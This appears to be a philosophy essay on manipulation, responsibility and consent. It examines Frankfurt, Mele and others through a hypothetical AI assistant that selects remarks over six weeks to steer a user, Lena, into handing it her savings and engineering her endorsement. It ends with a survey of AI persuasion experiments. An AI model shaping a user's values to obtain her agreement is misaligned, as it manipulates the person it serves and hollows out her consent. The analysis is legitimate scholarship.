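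Some defenders of the hard line appeal to fiction. The Doctor in *Star Trek: Voyager* is a hologram who follows a program, and he worries that he may therefore deserve no praise for saving a man's life. He can still seem to deserve it, yet Plum seems innocent to many readers when neuroscientists have programmed him from birth. One explanation is that a thought experiment describes a mechanism in a few lines, while a television series lets us follow a character as he weighs his options, and we weigh them with him.

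The obvious objection is that viewers have forgotten about the program. The defender replies that the Doctor has to set it aside too, because knowing that a program will settle his decision doesn't help him make it. He must still consider the reasons on each side, and the defender says we should judge him from the point of view from which he decides. Moore complains that such replies rely too heavily on how things look to the agent, and that complaint applies here. The argument is also weaker for consent than for praise or blame. It may be right to take up Lena's point of view when we judge what she did, but the assistant has to decide for itself whether to rely on her yes, and it has no need to ignore how it got that yes. It also chose its remarks to get her signature, whereas the Doctor's creator did not foresee or intend the Doctor's particular actions.

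The last consideration is political. Suppose Lena's brother believes that she would never have signed without the assistant's influence. If her consent counts only when her values have the right history, he has an excuse for disregarding what she sincerely says she wants, and he could use the same excuse about her religion or her marriage. A determined relative could find fault with the history of almost anyone's values. A structural theory protects Lena from this, but so does a distinction between invalidating her consent and giving someone else authority over her. Even if the assistant's methods invalidate her consent to let it manage her savings, her brother gains no right to manage them. Lena would still lose something, because the assistant would have to refuse to do what she wants.

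### Responsible for the act but not the character

A structural theorist can give history some role, and McKenna thinks everyone has to. If two equally drunk drivers crash, but one chose to drink and the other had tequila forced down his throat, only the first is responsible. McKenna considers this uncontroversial, since the first driver's responsibility derives from an earlier free choice. The dispute is about actions that are free in their own right.

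For those actions McKenna offers a more moderate version of the view, which he defends without committing himself to it. He suggests that if a manipulated woman and an ordinary woman have the same values and do the same thing, they are equally responsible for doing it, but the ordinary woman is also responsible for the character behind it, because she freely helped to form that character. The difference we sense between them is therefore real, but it doesn't show that only the ordinary woman is responsible for the act. The manipulated woman has also suffered a serious wrong, which may be a reason to be lenient with her, or not to blame her at all, even if she is blameworthy.

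Others concede more. De Marco and Cyr report that Cyr thinks compatibilists must accept that some manipulated agents are less responsible for what they do. Mele goes further and still argues, partly from cases like Sally's, that a person's history can determine whether she is responsible for an action at all.

McKenna's moderate version is attractive in Lena's case, although it needs some adjustment. She is responsible for signing. She is also partly responsible for coming to prefer ease because, unlike Sally, she could have resisted the change. But the assistant caused much of that change by choosing what she would consider. So one can hold that the signature is hers and also that the assistant wronged her in how it shaped the preference behind her signature. This leaves open whether the wrong cancels the permission.

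### Lena's endorsement

On both structural theories, Lena's agreement is her own. She wants to hand over her accounts, and she wants her liking for ease to decide the matter rather than her remaining attachment to control, which meets Frankfurt's condition. She also judges the arrangement best and can defend it calmly, which meets Watson's. It makes no difference that the assistant would have tried something else if she had resisted. Frankfurt thinks the willing addict acts of his own free will, even though his craving would have moved him anyway.

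The theories do imply that some kinds of influence make consent less than fully a person's own. Suppose the assistant had made Lena anxious about an unpaid bill late one night, and she had signed to make the anxiety stop, while wishing she were not the sort of person who gives in. She would then resemble the unwilling addict. Tonya might resemble him too, if she gives in to Irving's guilt-tripping and despises herself for it. A structural theory explains well why such agreement seems less than fully the person's own, because she sides with the part of herself that opposes it.

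But the assistant could remove this defect by influencing her more. Suppose it predicts in the fifth week that Lena will want the easier life but disapprove of herself for wanting it. It therefore mentions, truthfully, that several people she admires never look at their own accounts. Her disapproval fades, and she signs wholeheartedly. The assistant has now engineered her endorsement as well as her desire, and on Frankfurt's theory this makes the agreement more her own than if it had engineered only the desire. Frankfurt places no restriction on how people form their second-order volitions, and says they may even do so capriciously.

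Frankfurt could reply that Lena is better off without inner conflict, whoever removed it. That seems right, and it may be all that matters if the question is how well her life is going. But consent is supposed to protect her from the party that wants her agreement, and here that party can produce the endorsement that would count as proof that the agreement is hers. Experiments on choice blindness, in which people sincerely defend choices they did not make, suggest that this may not be difficult.

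In the 2005 lectures, Frankfurt says that people who accept their own motives "consent" to having those desires and to being influenced by them. If we doubt Lena's consent to the assistant because the assistant arranged it, we have the same reason to doubt this inner consent. Frankfurt hints at a stricter view in his 1971 paper when he says that a person may feel a lack of freedom on realising that his will matches his second-order volitions only by happy chance, and not through his own doing. Lena might feel much the same if she learned that the assistant had produced the match. But in the later lectures Frankfurt allows that blind chance could produce a free will, so he can't treat the source of the match as a defect.

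### Asking again at a higher level

A natural repair is to ask Lena whether she also endorses her endorsement. She wants ease to outweigh other considerations, but does she want to be someone who wants that? If she says yes, we can ask whether she endorses that answer too, and there seems to be no principled place to stop.

Watson uses this regress against Frankfurt. Second-order volitions are themselves only desires, he argues, so adding one to a conflict just adds another competing desire. A person could be a wanton about her second-order desires, not caring which of them prevails, and the same could happen at every level above. Frankfurt had partly anticipated this objection, saying that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels, so that no further question remains. Watson finds this arbitrary. If a decisive commitment is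 only a refusal to go on asking, it doesn't explain why the last desire is more the person's own than the others.

Frankfurt revised his account more than once in response. In the 1987 version, as described in a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on compatibilism, a person identifies with a desire if she has an unopposed higher-order volition to act on it and judges that further deliberation would not change her mind. An addict who has given up the struggle could meet this condition out of resignation, so in 1994 Frankfurt added that identification must be active. His 2005 lectures again allow people to accept their motives in "weary resignation", which makes it hard to know how much activity he requires. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, argues that Frankfurt's later accounts stop the regress but still don't adequately explain what makes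 someone a person, which was Frankfurt's aim.

Stopping the regress would still not be enough for Lena. She isn't resigned, and she judges that more thought would leave her decision unchanged. Given what the assistant left out, she may be wrong, but Frankfurt's condition requires only that she make the judgement. He could require that she would still endorse her choice if she were properly acquainted with both sides, and he says in a footnote to the lectures that his account of what matters to people could accommodate such a change. This would help Lena more than another level of endorsement, but her present endorsement would no longer settle whether her consent is her own.

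Watson does not rely on a hierarchy of desires. He thinks people usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires they want to act on, and their desires about desires follow from the answer. A person can reject some of her values from the standpoint of others, but she can't step back from all of them at once and still have a point of view. According to the Stanford supplement, David Velleman thinks this still leaves the original question of why a person's value judgements should represent her any more than her higher-order desires do. Lena's case raises a more practical difficulty, because the assistant changed the order of her values, and Watson would have her assess the result with the values she now has.

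### Asking how well it fits

The other repair is to ask whether Lena's preference for ease fits the rest of her psychology. Frankfurt's 2002 reply similarly requires that a person's desires and attitudes be fairly well integrated into his general psychic condition. Otherwise they are "disruptive intruders" and not really his. This could explain what is wrong with the implant. If it makes ease matter more to Lena a moment before she signs, her new preference may have no connection to her plans, her habits or her opinion of people who let others run their affairs.

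Michael Bratman's theory, which the Stanford supplement also covers, gives time a larger role. Bratman holds that a person's policies for governing herself, such as a policy of working after dinner, express where she stands because they connect her activities over the years, as her identity does. On this view, if manipulators break the connections between someone's present mind and her past, she is not responsible for what she then does. Frankfurt similarly holds that caring about something means wanting to go on wanting it and being ready to revive the desire if it weakens. One could therefore ask Lena again in six months, after the assistant has gone a long time without mentioning money. If her enthusiasm has gone, she probably never cared about ease as much as she thought.

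These tests are better than another level of endorsement, because they at least catch changes that are hasty or need constant upkeep. But the changes a skilled persuader makes will pass them. Lena already valued convenience a little, so the assistant did not have to insert a foreign value. It connected convenience to things she cared about more, such as her evenings. It worked gradually, so there was no break between her past and present attitudes. After six months of free evenings, she may be more attached to the arrangement than when she signed. The assistant could also use its model of her to predict which new attitudes would last and which would clash with the rest of her character, and then choose the ones that fit.

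The system that shapes Lena from birth would secure her full endorsement even more easily. The Stanford supplement raises this difficulty for Bratman, since Pereboom's neuroscientists could program Plum's long-term plans and commitments into him at the start of his life. If all of Lena's values came from such a system, she would have no older attachment to being in control that could conflict with her new preference, and her love of ease would fit everything else about her.

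## What do Mele's cases of implanted values show?

Mele argues against structural theories of responsibility, held by Frankfurt and others, on which it makes no difference how a person came to be as she is. He compares pairs of people who now have much the same values and capacities but came to have them in different ways. If one is responsible for what she does and the other isn't, responsibility can't depend only on present psychology. The argument isn't aimed at compatibilism, since a compatibilist can hold a historical theory.

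### Two pairs

In his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, Mele describes two philosophers, Ann and Beth, who have the same dean. Cyr retells their story in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Beth is just as talented, but she values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has refined over years of careful reflection. The dean wants her to be more like Ann. Without telling either woman, he hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive, and they attribute it to her peculiar hierarchy of values. Brainwashers then give Beth the same hierarchy and remove whatever competes with it. When Beth reflects on her new values, she finds that they fully support a life of philosophical work, and she embraces that life wholeheartedly.

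Mele says Beth now has "ersatz self-government", because the dean and his helpers took control of the direction of her life. Talbert (2009) notes in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* that Mele is explicitly discussing autonomy here, but clearly thinks Beth's responsibility is in doubt too.

The pair of cases in Mele's 2019 book, *Manipulated Agents*, is more serious. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger he enjoyed torturing animals but sometimes felt guilty about it, so he freely set out to become wholehearted about his cruelty, and succeeded. Today he killed a homeless man called Don. Sally, the gentle woman whose values psychologists replace while she sleeps, also shaped her own character. Cyr's *Review of Alfred Mele's Manipulated Agents* quotes the longer version of her story, in which she saw herself as a teenager, with some justification, as self-centred, petty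 and somewhat cruel, and worked hard to improve. By the time the psychologists reach her, seriously hurting anyone is not an option for her.

The manipulators erase the values that stand in the way and implant Chuck's, but leave her memory alone. Sally wakes up wanting to kill George, a neighbour she has always found unpleasant. The desire surprises her. She thinks it over, correctly judges that it fits her values, sees no good reason to hold back if she can get away with it, and kills him that afternoon. When she falls asleep, they undo everything they did.

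Mele judges that Chuck is responsible for his killing and Sally is not responsible for hers. According to Cyr, an appendix to the book reports that most participants in experiments with similar cases seem to agree. Mele also reverses the story. Chuck wakes up with Sally's values and spends the day on charitable deeds that would have been unthinkable to him before. Many people think he deserves no credit for them. De Marco and Cyr point out that this version is awkward for anyone who explains Sally's innocence by saying that she couldn't do the right thing for the right reasons, because the reformed Chuck can.

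### From a pair of cases to a theory

Sally meets Frankfurt's conditions as well as Chuck does. She has no reservations about her desire, and it fits the rest of her current values. If she still isn't responsible, those conditions are not enough for responsibility.

A structural theorist might add a condition that Chuck meets and Sally fails. Sally's desire surprises her and conflicts with her memories of a gentle life, so perhaps a responsible person's values have to fit her memories. But Mele's general claim, which he restates in *Moral Responsibility: Agents' Histories and Little Agents* (2025), compares two versions of the same agent. They share an internal condition, meaning every truth about her psychology that leaves open how she came to be that way, and differ only in their history. Mele holds that people are sometimes responsible partly because of their history, so that a different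 history would have left them not responsible for the same act. No further structural condition can distinguish the two versions, since they are internally the same. The comparison is harder to imagine than Chuck and Sally, since it requires someone who made herself a killer and yet wakes up surprised to be one.

Mele uses the word "value" in a deliberately thin sense. To value something in this sense, a person must have some positive motivation towards it and believe that it is good. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug but doesn't think it is good, so he does not value it. Mele's definition is much easier to satisfy than Watson's. By Mele's definition, Lena valued both control and ease before she spoke to the assistant, and she still values both when she signs.

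Mele's earlier work also relied on the idea of an unsheddable value. In a 2013 article on when compatibilists should bite the bullet, he roughly defines a value as unsheddable for a person over a period if she can neither get rid of it nor significantly weaken it during that period. Talbert explains that this depends on her actual psychology and circumstances, so she may be practically unable to shed a value that she could have lost if things had been quite different.

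Whether Beth can shed her new values matters because, if she could drop them the moment she noticed them, keeping them would be her own doing. Mele imagines a woman, Mabel, who can immediately undo any mental change that manipulators bring about. She is plausibly responsible for what she does, whatever they have done to her, but no real person has this ability. In his 2019 book, Mele dropped unsheddable values from his principle. Cyr says he did so partly because his terminology had caused confusion in his exchanges with McKenna. Mele now asks what the agent was able to do when she acted.

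### The 2019 principle

According to Mele's principle, a person does not act freely, and is not morally responsible for what he does, if all four of these conditions hold:

1. For years, until the manipulators got to him, his values ruled out his even wanting to do this kind of thing.
2. He was morally responsible for having long-standing values that ruled it out.
3. Shortly before he acted, manipulators suddenly and radically transformed his values, which made the action attractive to him. He had not agreed to this and bears no responsibility for it.
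4. Because of the transformation, either he cannot bring himself to do otherwise, or he can, but only thanks to values that the manipulation produced and that are radically unlike the ones he lost.

The inability in the last condition is the kind Martin Luther supposedly expressed when he said "Here I stand, I can do no other". Daniel Dennett takes him to have meant that he saw the situation too clearly to do anything else, not that his self-control had failed. *Historical Moral Responsibility and Manipulation via Deletion* (De Marco, 2021) illustrates this inability with another of Mele's pairs. Pat spent years turning himself from a mediocre father into a wonderful one, and now he cannot refuse to borrow money for his daughter's first year at college. Paul is selfish until scientists give him Pat's values overnight. The next day he takes out the same kind of loan, and he can't refuse either.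 Both men reason well, but Paul's inability comes from values that the scientists gave him.

Sally meets all four conditions. Even if she could have spared George, she might have done so only because she preferred to kill somebody else, and that preference would have come from the psychologists too.

The principle covers only extreme cases. In Mele's milder example, Carl has resolved to eat no snacks for six months. He gets a medium-strength urge for a snack about twice a day and gives in on roughly one day in ten. A manipulator flashes a subliminal message that produces one more such urge, and Carl eats the snack. Mele finds it plausible that Carl is as responsible for this lapse as for his others. So on Mele's view, bypassing is not enough to remove responsibility. De Marco (2019), in *Brain Interventions, Moral Responsibility, and Control over One's Mental Life*, argues that it shouldn't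 be, because we probably acquire many of our attitudes without using our capacities to assess them and are still responsible for acting on them.

Consent matters for a similar reason. If Sally had asked the psychologists to make her a killer, her former values would hardly excuse her. It matters less that psychologists caused the change. The principle mentions manipulation, but Mele wrote in 2009 that he expected most readers who excuse Beth to also excuse her if a brain tumour had changed her values.

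### Why Mele asks only that a bad history be absent

Mele's historical requirement is what philosophers call a negative requirement, because anyone who escapes his four conditions satisfies it, including someone with no history at all. A positive requirement would demand a past of the right kind, such as one in which the person had acted before or had a chance to assess her values. Ann's years of effort seem to be just what Beth lacks, which favors a positive requirement, but Mele holds back from one because of cases involving very unusual hypothetical people.

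Mele describes Athena, who comes into existence by magic with a full set of beliefs, desires and values, and a strong ability to shed any she dislikes. Mele thinks that, if she is possible, she could be responsible for something she does in her first moment, when she has no past. David Zimmerman calls such people instant agents, and McKenna's Suzie Instant is another. Instant agents may not be possible. On Donald Davidson's theory of how thoughts get their content, a being who appeared this way would have no thoughts, and so could not yet act.

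Mele's minutelings are meant to avoid that difficulty. Technicians grow cloned human bodies and keep them unconscious for years. They give each body the complete psychological profile of a real person, along with matching false memories. The new being wakes up, has a decision to make, and dies within a minute. His beliefs have a proper causal source, since they come from a real person's mind. His lack of a past as an agent is less clear, because one could argue that he is that real person, now in two places at once. Mele thinks they are two different people.

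Mele is agnostic about whether minutelings are responsible for what they decide. But if a minuteling might be responsible for his first act, it is risky to claim that nobody could be. Either answer is compatible with Mele's own principle, because nobody has erased a minuteling's earlier values.

If ordinary children ever become responsible for what they do, each of them must at some point perform a first action for which they are responsible, and that action must come from a state of mind for which they are not responsible at all. So it can't be a general rule that people are responsible only for acting on values they are responsible for having. Mele thinks a weaker rule might be true, that people who act on values they aren't responsible for having lack full-blown responsibility. But he can't explain Sally's innocence just by saying that she didn't choose her new values, which is why his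 conditions deal so much with her old ones.

### Fischer and Ravizza on making a mechanism one's own

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza do impose a positive requirement. They focus on the mechanism behind an action, such as the agent's ordinary practical reasoning, and hold that he must have made it his own by taking responsibility for it. This was Fischer's ground for excusing Plum when the neuroscientists press the button. To take responsibility, the agent must see himself as someone whose choices have effects in the world and as a fair target for reactive attitudes, such as gratitude and resentment. He must also base both beliefs appropriately on his evidence. A child normally gets this evidence by acting and seeing what follows, including how other people respond, so an agent seems to need a past to meet the requirement.

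In the 2025 paper, Mele asks why a responsible agent should need a past. Fischer and Ravizza must show either that an instant agent could not see himself in the way they describe, or that this view of himself could not help make him responsible unless he acquired it by acting. Mele also thinks that their examples of hypnosis and brainwashing give less support to a historical theory than Fischer and Ravizza need. The examples may show that a responsible person must not have had such experiences, but they don't show that he must have had any particular experiences.

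Mele's counterexample is Phil, a kind man who gives time and money to good causes but believes on philosophical grounds that nobody is a fair target for praise or blame. One night surgeons implant the opposite belief, without drawing on his experience as an agent. The next morning he helps to build a house for charity, as he often does, and for once thinks he deserves some credit. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory he deserves none, because the implanted belief didn't come from his evidence. Mele doubts that many readers will agree, and he seems right. The reason is surely that Phil was already generous and the surgeons left his generosity alone. If they had made a miser generous, readers would hesitate, as they do over Paul. In these stories, reversing someone's values troubles people much more than tampering with his view of himself as an agent.

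McKenna has suggested a different positive requirement, which De Marco examines in the 2021 paper. If a value that an agent cannot currently shed helps produce a free action, she must have had an opportunity to assess, endorse and sustain it. De Marco finds it hard to say how much opportunity is enough. Paul wakes up, wonders why he suddenly cares so much about his daughter, reflects carefully, and embraces his new values before he takes out the loan. If he has had enough opportunity, the requirement doesn't excuse him, but if he hasn't, young children may never have enough to perform their first free action. In a later article, *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism* (2021), McKenna proposes a nonhistorical theory for children who are just becoming agents and a minimal positive requirement for morally developed people.

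Lena would probably satisfy either kind of positive requirement. She took responsibility for her ordinary reasoning long ago, and she reasoned in the ordinary way when she signed. She also had six weeks to assess her growing preference for ease. One could object that she had a fair opportunity to assess only what the assistant chose to show her, but neither requirement, as it stands, settles whether that makes the opportunity inadequate.

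### Blaming Beth

Talbert accepts that some manipulated people are blameless, such as the brainwashed soldiers in the thriller *The Manchurian Candidate*, who do what their handlers want without their own values playing any part. He thinks Beth is different. In another version of her story, Mele has manipulators turn her into a psychological duplicate of a murderer. For Talbert, blame is a response to the contempt or disregard that people show in what they do. If this Beth calmly decides that her own pleasure is worth somebody else's injury, she shows contempt, whoever gave her her values. Talbert thinks values can hardly fail to belong to the person who acts on them. He thinks we should ask whether the person, after the manipulation, can make judgements about other people's interests and act on those judgements.

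Talbert then considers the victim's position. Suppose the dean's brainwashers have made Beth so ambitious that she deliberately injures Ann to set back Ann's research. If Ann may not blame Beth, she has to think of the injury as an accident or as something like a mauling by a wild animal. Talbert thinks this fails to take the wrong seriously. He agrees that the dean wronged Beth, but thinks a person who has been wronged can still wrong someone else.

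This is a good argument about blame, but it is less useful for consent. It depends on Beth injuring someone who is entitled to resent it. Lena injures nobody else by signing. If anyone has a complaint, it is Lena, and the party relying on her signature is the one that influenced her.

Talbert has two further objections to historical theories. One is that it would be absurd if ten years could pass without Beth ever deserving praise or blame. Mele's principle avoids this because it covers only very recent manipulation. But then something must restore Beth's responsibility, and Talbert doubts that reflection could do it, because her implanted values would influence how she later judged them. In one of Mele's cases, Beth does a year of hard philosophical work and comes to embrace her new values as part of a package that supports what she always valued most, which the brainwashers never touched.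 Cyr wonders why this could not happen on the first morning. De Marco suggests in a 2019 paper that responsibility could return as the person assesses the new trait using attitudes she had before the change. That seems the most promising answer to Talbert, though it works only if the manipulators left enough of those attitudes in place.

The other objection concerns Chuck, who made himself wholeheartedly cruel. Only someone who already found such a life attractive would have tried to do that. Talbert asks why, if Chuck must be responsible for becoming cruel, he needn't also be responsible for having found cruelty attractive, and so on back to his birth. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks people must be responsible for their values before they can be responsible for acting on them. Mele rejects that requirement, partly because of what it would imply about children, so he avoids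 the regress.

Other philosophers accept that manipulated people are responsible. Cyr quotes Manuel Vargas on a version of the story in which Beth has evil values for a single day. Vargas has the intuition that she is responsible for what she does that day, even if she is her old self the next morning. David Brink describes Fig, whose psychosis gives her the delusion that Plum is a threat but leaves her too incompetent to act on it. Manipulators restore her ability to respond to reasons, and she kills Plum. Brink thinks she has no more excuse than anyone else who kills out of dislike or distrust. One can agree with Brink about Fig without agreeing with Vargas about Beth, because nothing in Fig's story suggests that her earlier values ruled out killing.

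Mele argues that compatibilists don't have to hold Sally responsible. According to Cyr's review, several who do, including Frankfurt, have claimed that compatibilism requires a structural theory. They worry that if Sally's history excuses her, everyone's history excuses them in a deterministic world. Mele replies that even if compatibilists must call Ernie responsible, though a goddess designed him as a zygote, it does not follow that they must say the same of Sally. The psychologists took away a good character that Sally had made for herself, whereas Ernie had no earlier character to lose. This clear difference removes one motive for holding Sally responsible, but it won't persuade Vargas, who doesn't share the intuition that she isn't.

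Cyr prefers the view that Beth is responsible, but less so than Ann. He thinks luck in being the sort of person one is reduces responsibility without eliminating it, and that people outgrow such luck gradually as they shape themselves. One of his arguments extends Carl's case into a long series in which the subliminal messages get stronger, until someone changes Carl's values as thoroughly as the dean's brainwashers changed Beth's. Mele says that Carl is responsible at the start of the series and not at the end, which allows for a sharp line somewhere between. Cyr finds it more plausible that responsibility declines gradually along the series. Mele could accept this and keep his principle, which applies only to the far end.

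### Lena and the four conditions

Mele's first condition is met only if Lena's earlier values ruled out even a desire to hand over her accounts. They almost certainly didn't. She cared most about control, but she also valued convenience, and anyone who values convenience may sometimes wish that somebody else would deal with the bank. The condition would be met if letting others run her money had been unthinkable to her, as hurting people was to Sally.

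She was probably responsible for her old priorities, as most adults are. But the second condition concerns responsibility for values that ruled the action out. Her old priorities didn't rule it out, so strictly she fails this condition too.

Lena meets some parts of the third condition. The influence was recent, and she never consented to the way the assistant chose its remarks, since she didn't know about it. Whether true remarks in a conversation count as manipulation is open to dispute. The change in her values was neither sudden nor radical, since it took six weeks and altered the order of two things she already cared about.

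As for the fourth condition, Lena can still say no. Her attachment to control has weakened, but it is an old value, and she could refuse because of it. Nothing in the story suggests that she sees the case for signing so clearly that she, like Luther, could not do otherwise.

So Mele's principle does not imply that Lena's agreement is unfree, but it does not imply that the agreement is free, or her own, either. The principle is that a person does not act freely if all four conditions hold, and it implies nothing about people who don't meet all four. In the same way, anyone who has just run a marathon is tired, but people who haven't run one may be tired too.

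The principle does not cover two other versions of Lena. It does not apply even to the Lena with the brain implant, because she already valued ease and so her earlier values did not rule out wanting to sign. Nor does it apply to the Lena whom a system has shaped from birth, because she has no earlier values for the system to overturn. If not meeting the four conditions were enough to make an agreement one's own, each Lena's agreement would count as her own.

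Mele recognises such cases. In the 2025 paper he describes Mike, a little rascal who would have been unkind to a playmate if manipulators had not replaced his values overnight with a nice boy's. Mike is too young to have been responsible for long-standing values, so he does not meet the four conditions, yet Mele is strongly disinclined to call him responsible for his kind act. His reasons are that manipulators had implanted the values behind the act, which were very different from Mike's own, and that there was no chance Mike would have done it without them.

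De Marco's 2021 paper adds an adult example closer to Lena's. Matt has made himself a good father but is still selfish in some ways. Scientists erase his parental values and implant nothing, and the next day he borrows money for a new car instead of his daughter's education. He seems no more responsible than Paul. But he had always been capable of wanting a car, and he acts on values he had all along, so Mele's conditions don't cover him. De Marco proposes revising the first condition to depend on whether the person's earlier values would have kept him from deciding to do this in a similar situation. The other revised conditions would take account of cases where someone acts on old values only because manipulators have removed or weakened the values that opposed them.

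The revision brings Lena's case closer to Matt's. Her old priorities may well have kept her from deciding to hand over her accounts, even if they allowed her to want to. Her old liking for ease now outweighs her attachment to control partly because the assistant let that attachment fade. She still differs from Matt in that her change was slow and came about through her own judgement.

These two differences do not always go together, and slowness seems the less important. If someone had put a drug in Lena's tea every evening for six weeks, her priorities might have shifted just as gradually, but that would not make her agreement any more her own. An honest conversation can change a person's mind overnight, and her new opinion is still her own. Daniel Sharp and David Wasserman, whose theory De Marco discusses in the 2019 paper, treat abruptness only as evidence that a person would reject a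 change if she thought about it properly. The case for calling Lena's agreement her own therefore depends mostly on the part her judgement played. Mele's reasons for excusing Mike apply to her only in part, because nobody implanted her liking for ease, although she might never have signed without the assistant.

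## Can present AI systems change what people believe and value?

Lena's story assumes that an assistant can predict which true remarks will sway her, change her priorities without her noticing, and leave her sincerely defending the new ones. Researchers have tested most of these abilities in chatbots, though usually one at a time and in a single short conversation. The evidence that chatbots can shift opinions by supplying information is strong, but the evidence that they can change what people value is much weaker.

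### Changing opinions with information

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that compared AI systems with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

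The humans had good reason to try hard, since the best could win up to £1,000. The debaters, four of whom were world champions, chose the topics and had about eight paid hours to research them. The table gives the results in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
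| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

As coaching, the debaters practised against the AI and looked at what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but they still lost. The AI normally replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers made it write at roughly their length and speed. The difference was then 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

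The slower AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims were more persuasive. The AI's advantage probably came largely from how much information it could supply. But the researchers restricted length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

This influence is quite unlike what the psychologists did to Sally, because participants read arguments and could reject them, as Lena could. But they may not have judged the arguments as well as they could, because long and rapid messages leave little time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility but note that opinions formed with little scrutiny usually fade faster, and the AI's effects did not fade faster than the human persuaders' did.

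Lena's assistant says only true things, but the chatbots in these experiments often made inaccurate claims. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three earlier experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Instructing the models to focus on facts and evidence increased their average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. But only 62% of the claims that one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made under that instruction were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In general, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

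It seems that an assistant limited to true statements might be nearly as persuasive as one without that limit, though neither study tested this. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. They also did not find that inaccurate claims made a model more persuasive once they controlled for the total number of claims.

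The effects fade. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In September 2026, five to ten months after the newer experiments, 2,782 participants rated the policies again. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about political opinion, but less so about consent, since Lena has to say yes only once. She also talks to the assistant daily, and it is unclear whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

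### Predicting what will work

In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a method similar to the one Lena's assistant uses to choose its remarks. They used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicted how much a reply would change a participant's opinion, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of open-source models. It added only about 0.6 points for models that their developers had already trained more heavily, possibly because those models' drafts were too similar to give much choice.

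Selecting remarks by their predicted effect works at least a little. Information about the individual participant helped even less. The researchers gave some models a participant's explanation of their view, and in some cases their age, gender and politics. This added 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalising the conversation added more than one point.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, report an experiment with 900 people. When GPT-4 had demographic information about its opponent in a short debate, it was more persuasive than a human debater 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. Part of this advantage may come from GPT-4's general ability rather than from that information, because the figure compares a personalised AI with humans.

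Both studies used fairly limited personal information, whereas Lena's assistant can read her accounts and has six weeks of conversations to learn from. Knowing that she resents spending her evenings on paperwork might reveal much more about which argument will move her than knowing her age and party. Todd's conjecture that manipulation draws on special knowledge of its target concerns this more personal kind of knowledge, which these experiments barely test.

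Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested more directly how well AI can predict a change of mind. They had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask a chatbot for everyday advice and rate a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after. They then gave four language models each transcript and the person's first rating, and asked them to predict the second. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual changes, accounting for about a fifth of the variation, and missed the final rating by 14 points on average. Adding demographic details and personality scores did not consistently improve the predictions.

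That is not a very good model of a person, especially as the models made their predictions after the conversation was over, whereas Lena's assistant has to predict how she will react to things it has not yet said. But these were older, general-purpose models with no special training for the task. The assistant also does not have to be right about every remark. If one fails, it can try another the next evening, and a slight advantage in choosing remarks might add up over six weeks.

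### Moral judgements two weeks later

A person can change her mind about a policy without changing her values, because she may have learned that the policy serves those values better than she thought. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to change the values themselves. They recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of about 23, and 47 completed a follow-up two weeks later. Participants rated eight scenarios on a scale from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly, and in another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep.

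After rating each scenario, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For half of the scenarios, a persuading chatbot tried to change the rating, and for the other half, a control chatbot discussed something neutral, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. The persuading chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for a stricter view if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it chose a direction at random.

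Its instructions resemble what Lena's assistant does. To make someone stricter, it was to bring up considerations such as foreseeable harm and the duties of a person's role. To make someone more lenient, it was to mention motives, pressure and whether the damage could be undone. It was never to reveal which way it was pushing. These are the average ratings:

| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
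|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Judgements shifted by about one and a quarter points when they became stricter and by half a point when they became more lenient. Teng and colleagues say the effect grew over the two weeks, but ratings at follow-up did not differ significantly from those just after the conversation.

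A problem with the design is that some of the change in ratings could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by more typical ones. Someone who hurriedly rates a scenario 2 when she would normally give it a 4 will probably choose a higher number if she rates it again, even if nobody has argued with her. The chatbot nearly always argued towards the middle of the scale, so regression and persuasion would move the ratings in the same direction. The control average in the table can't rule out regression, because it combines high and low ratings, whose movements would cancel.

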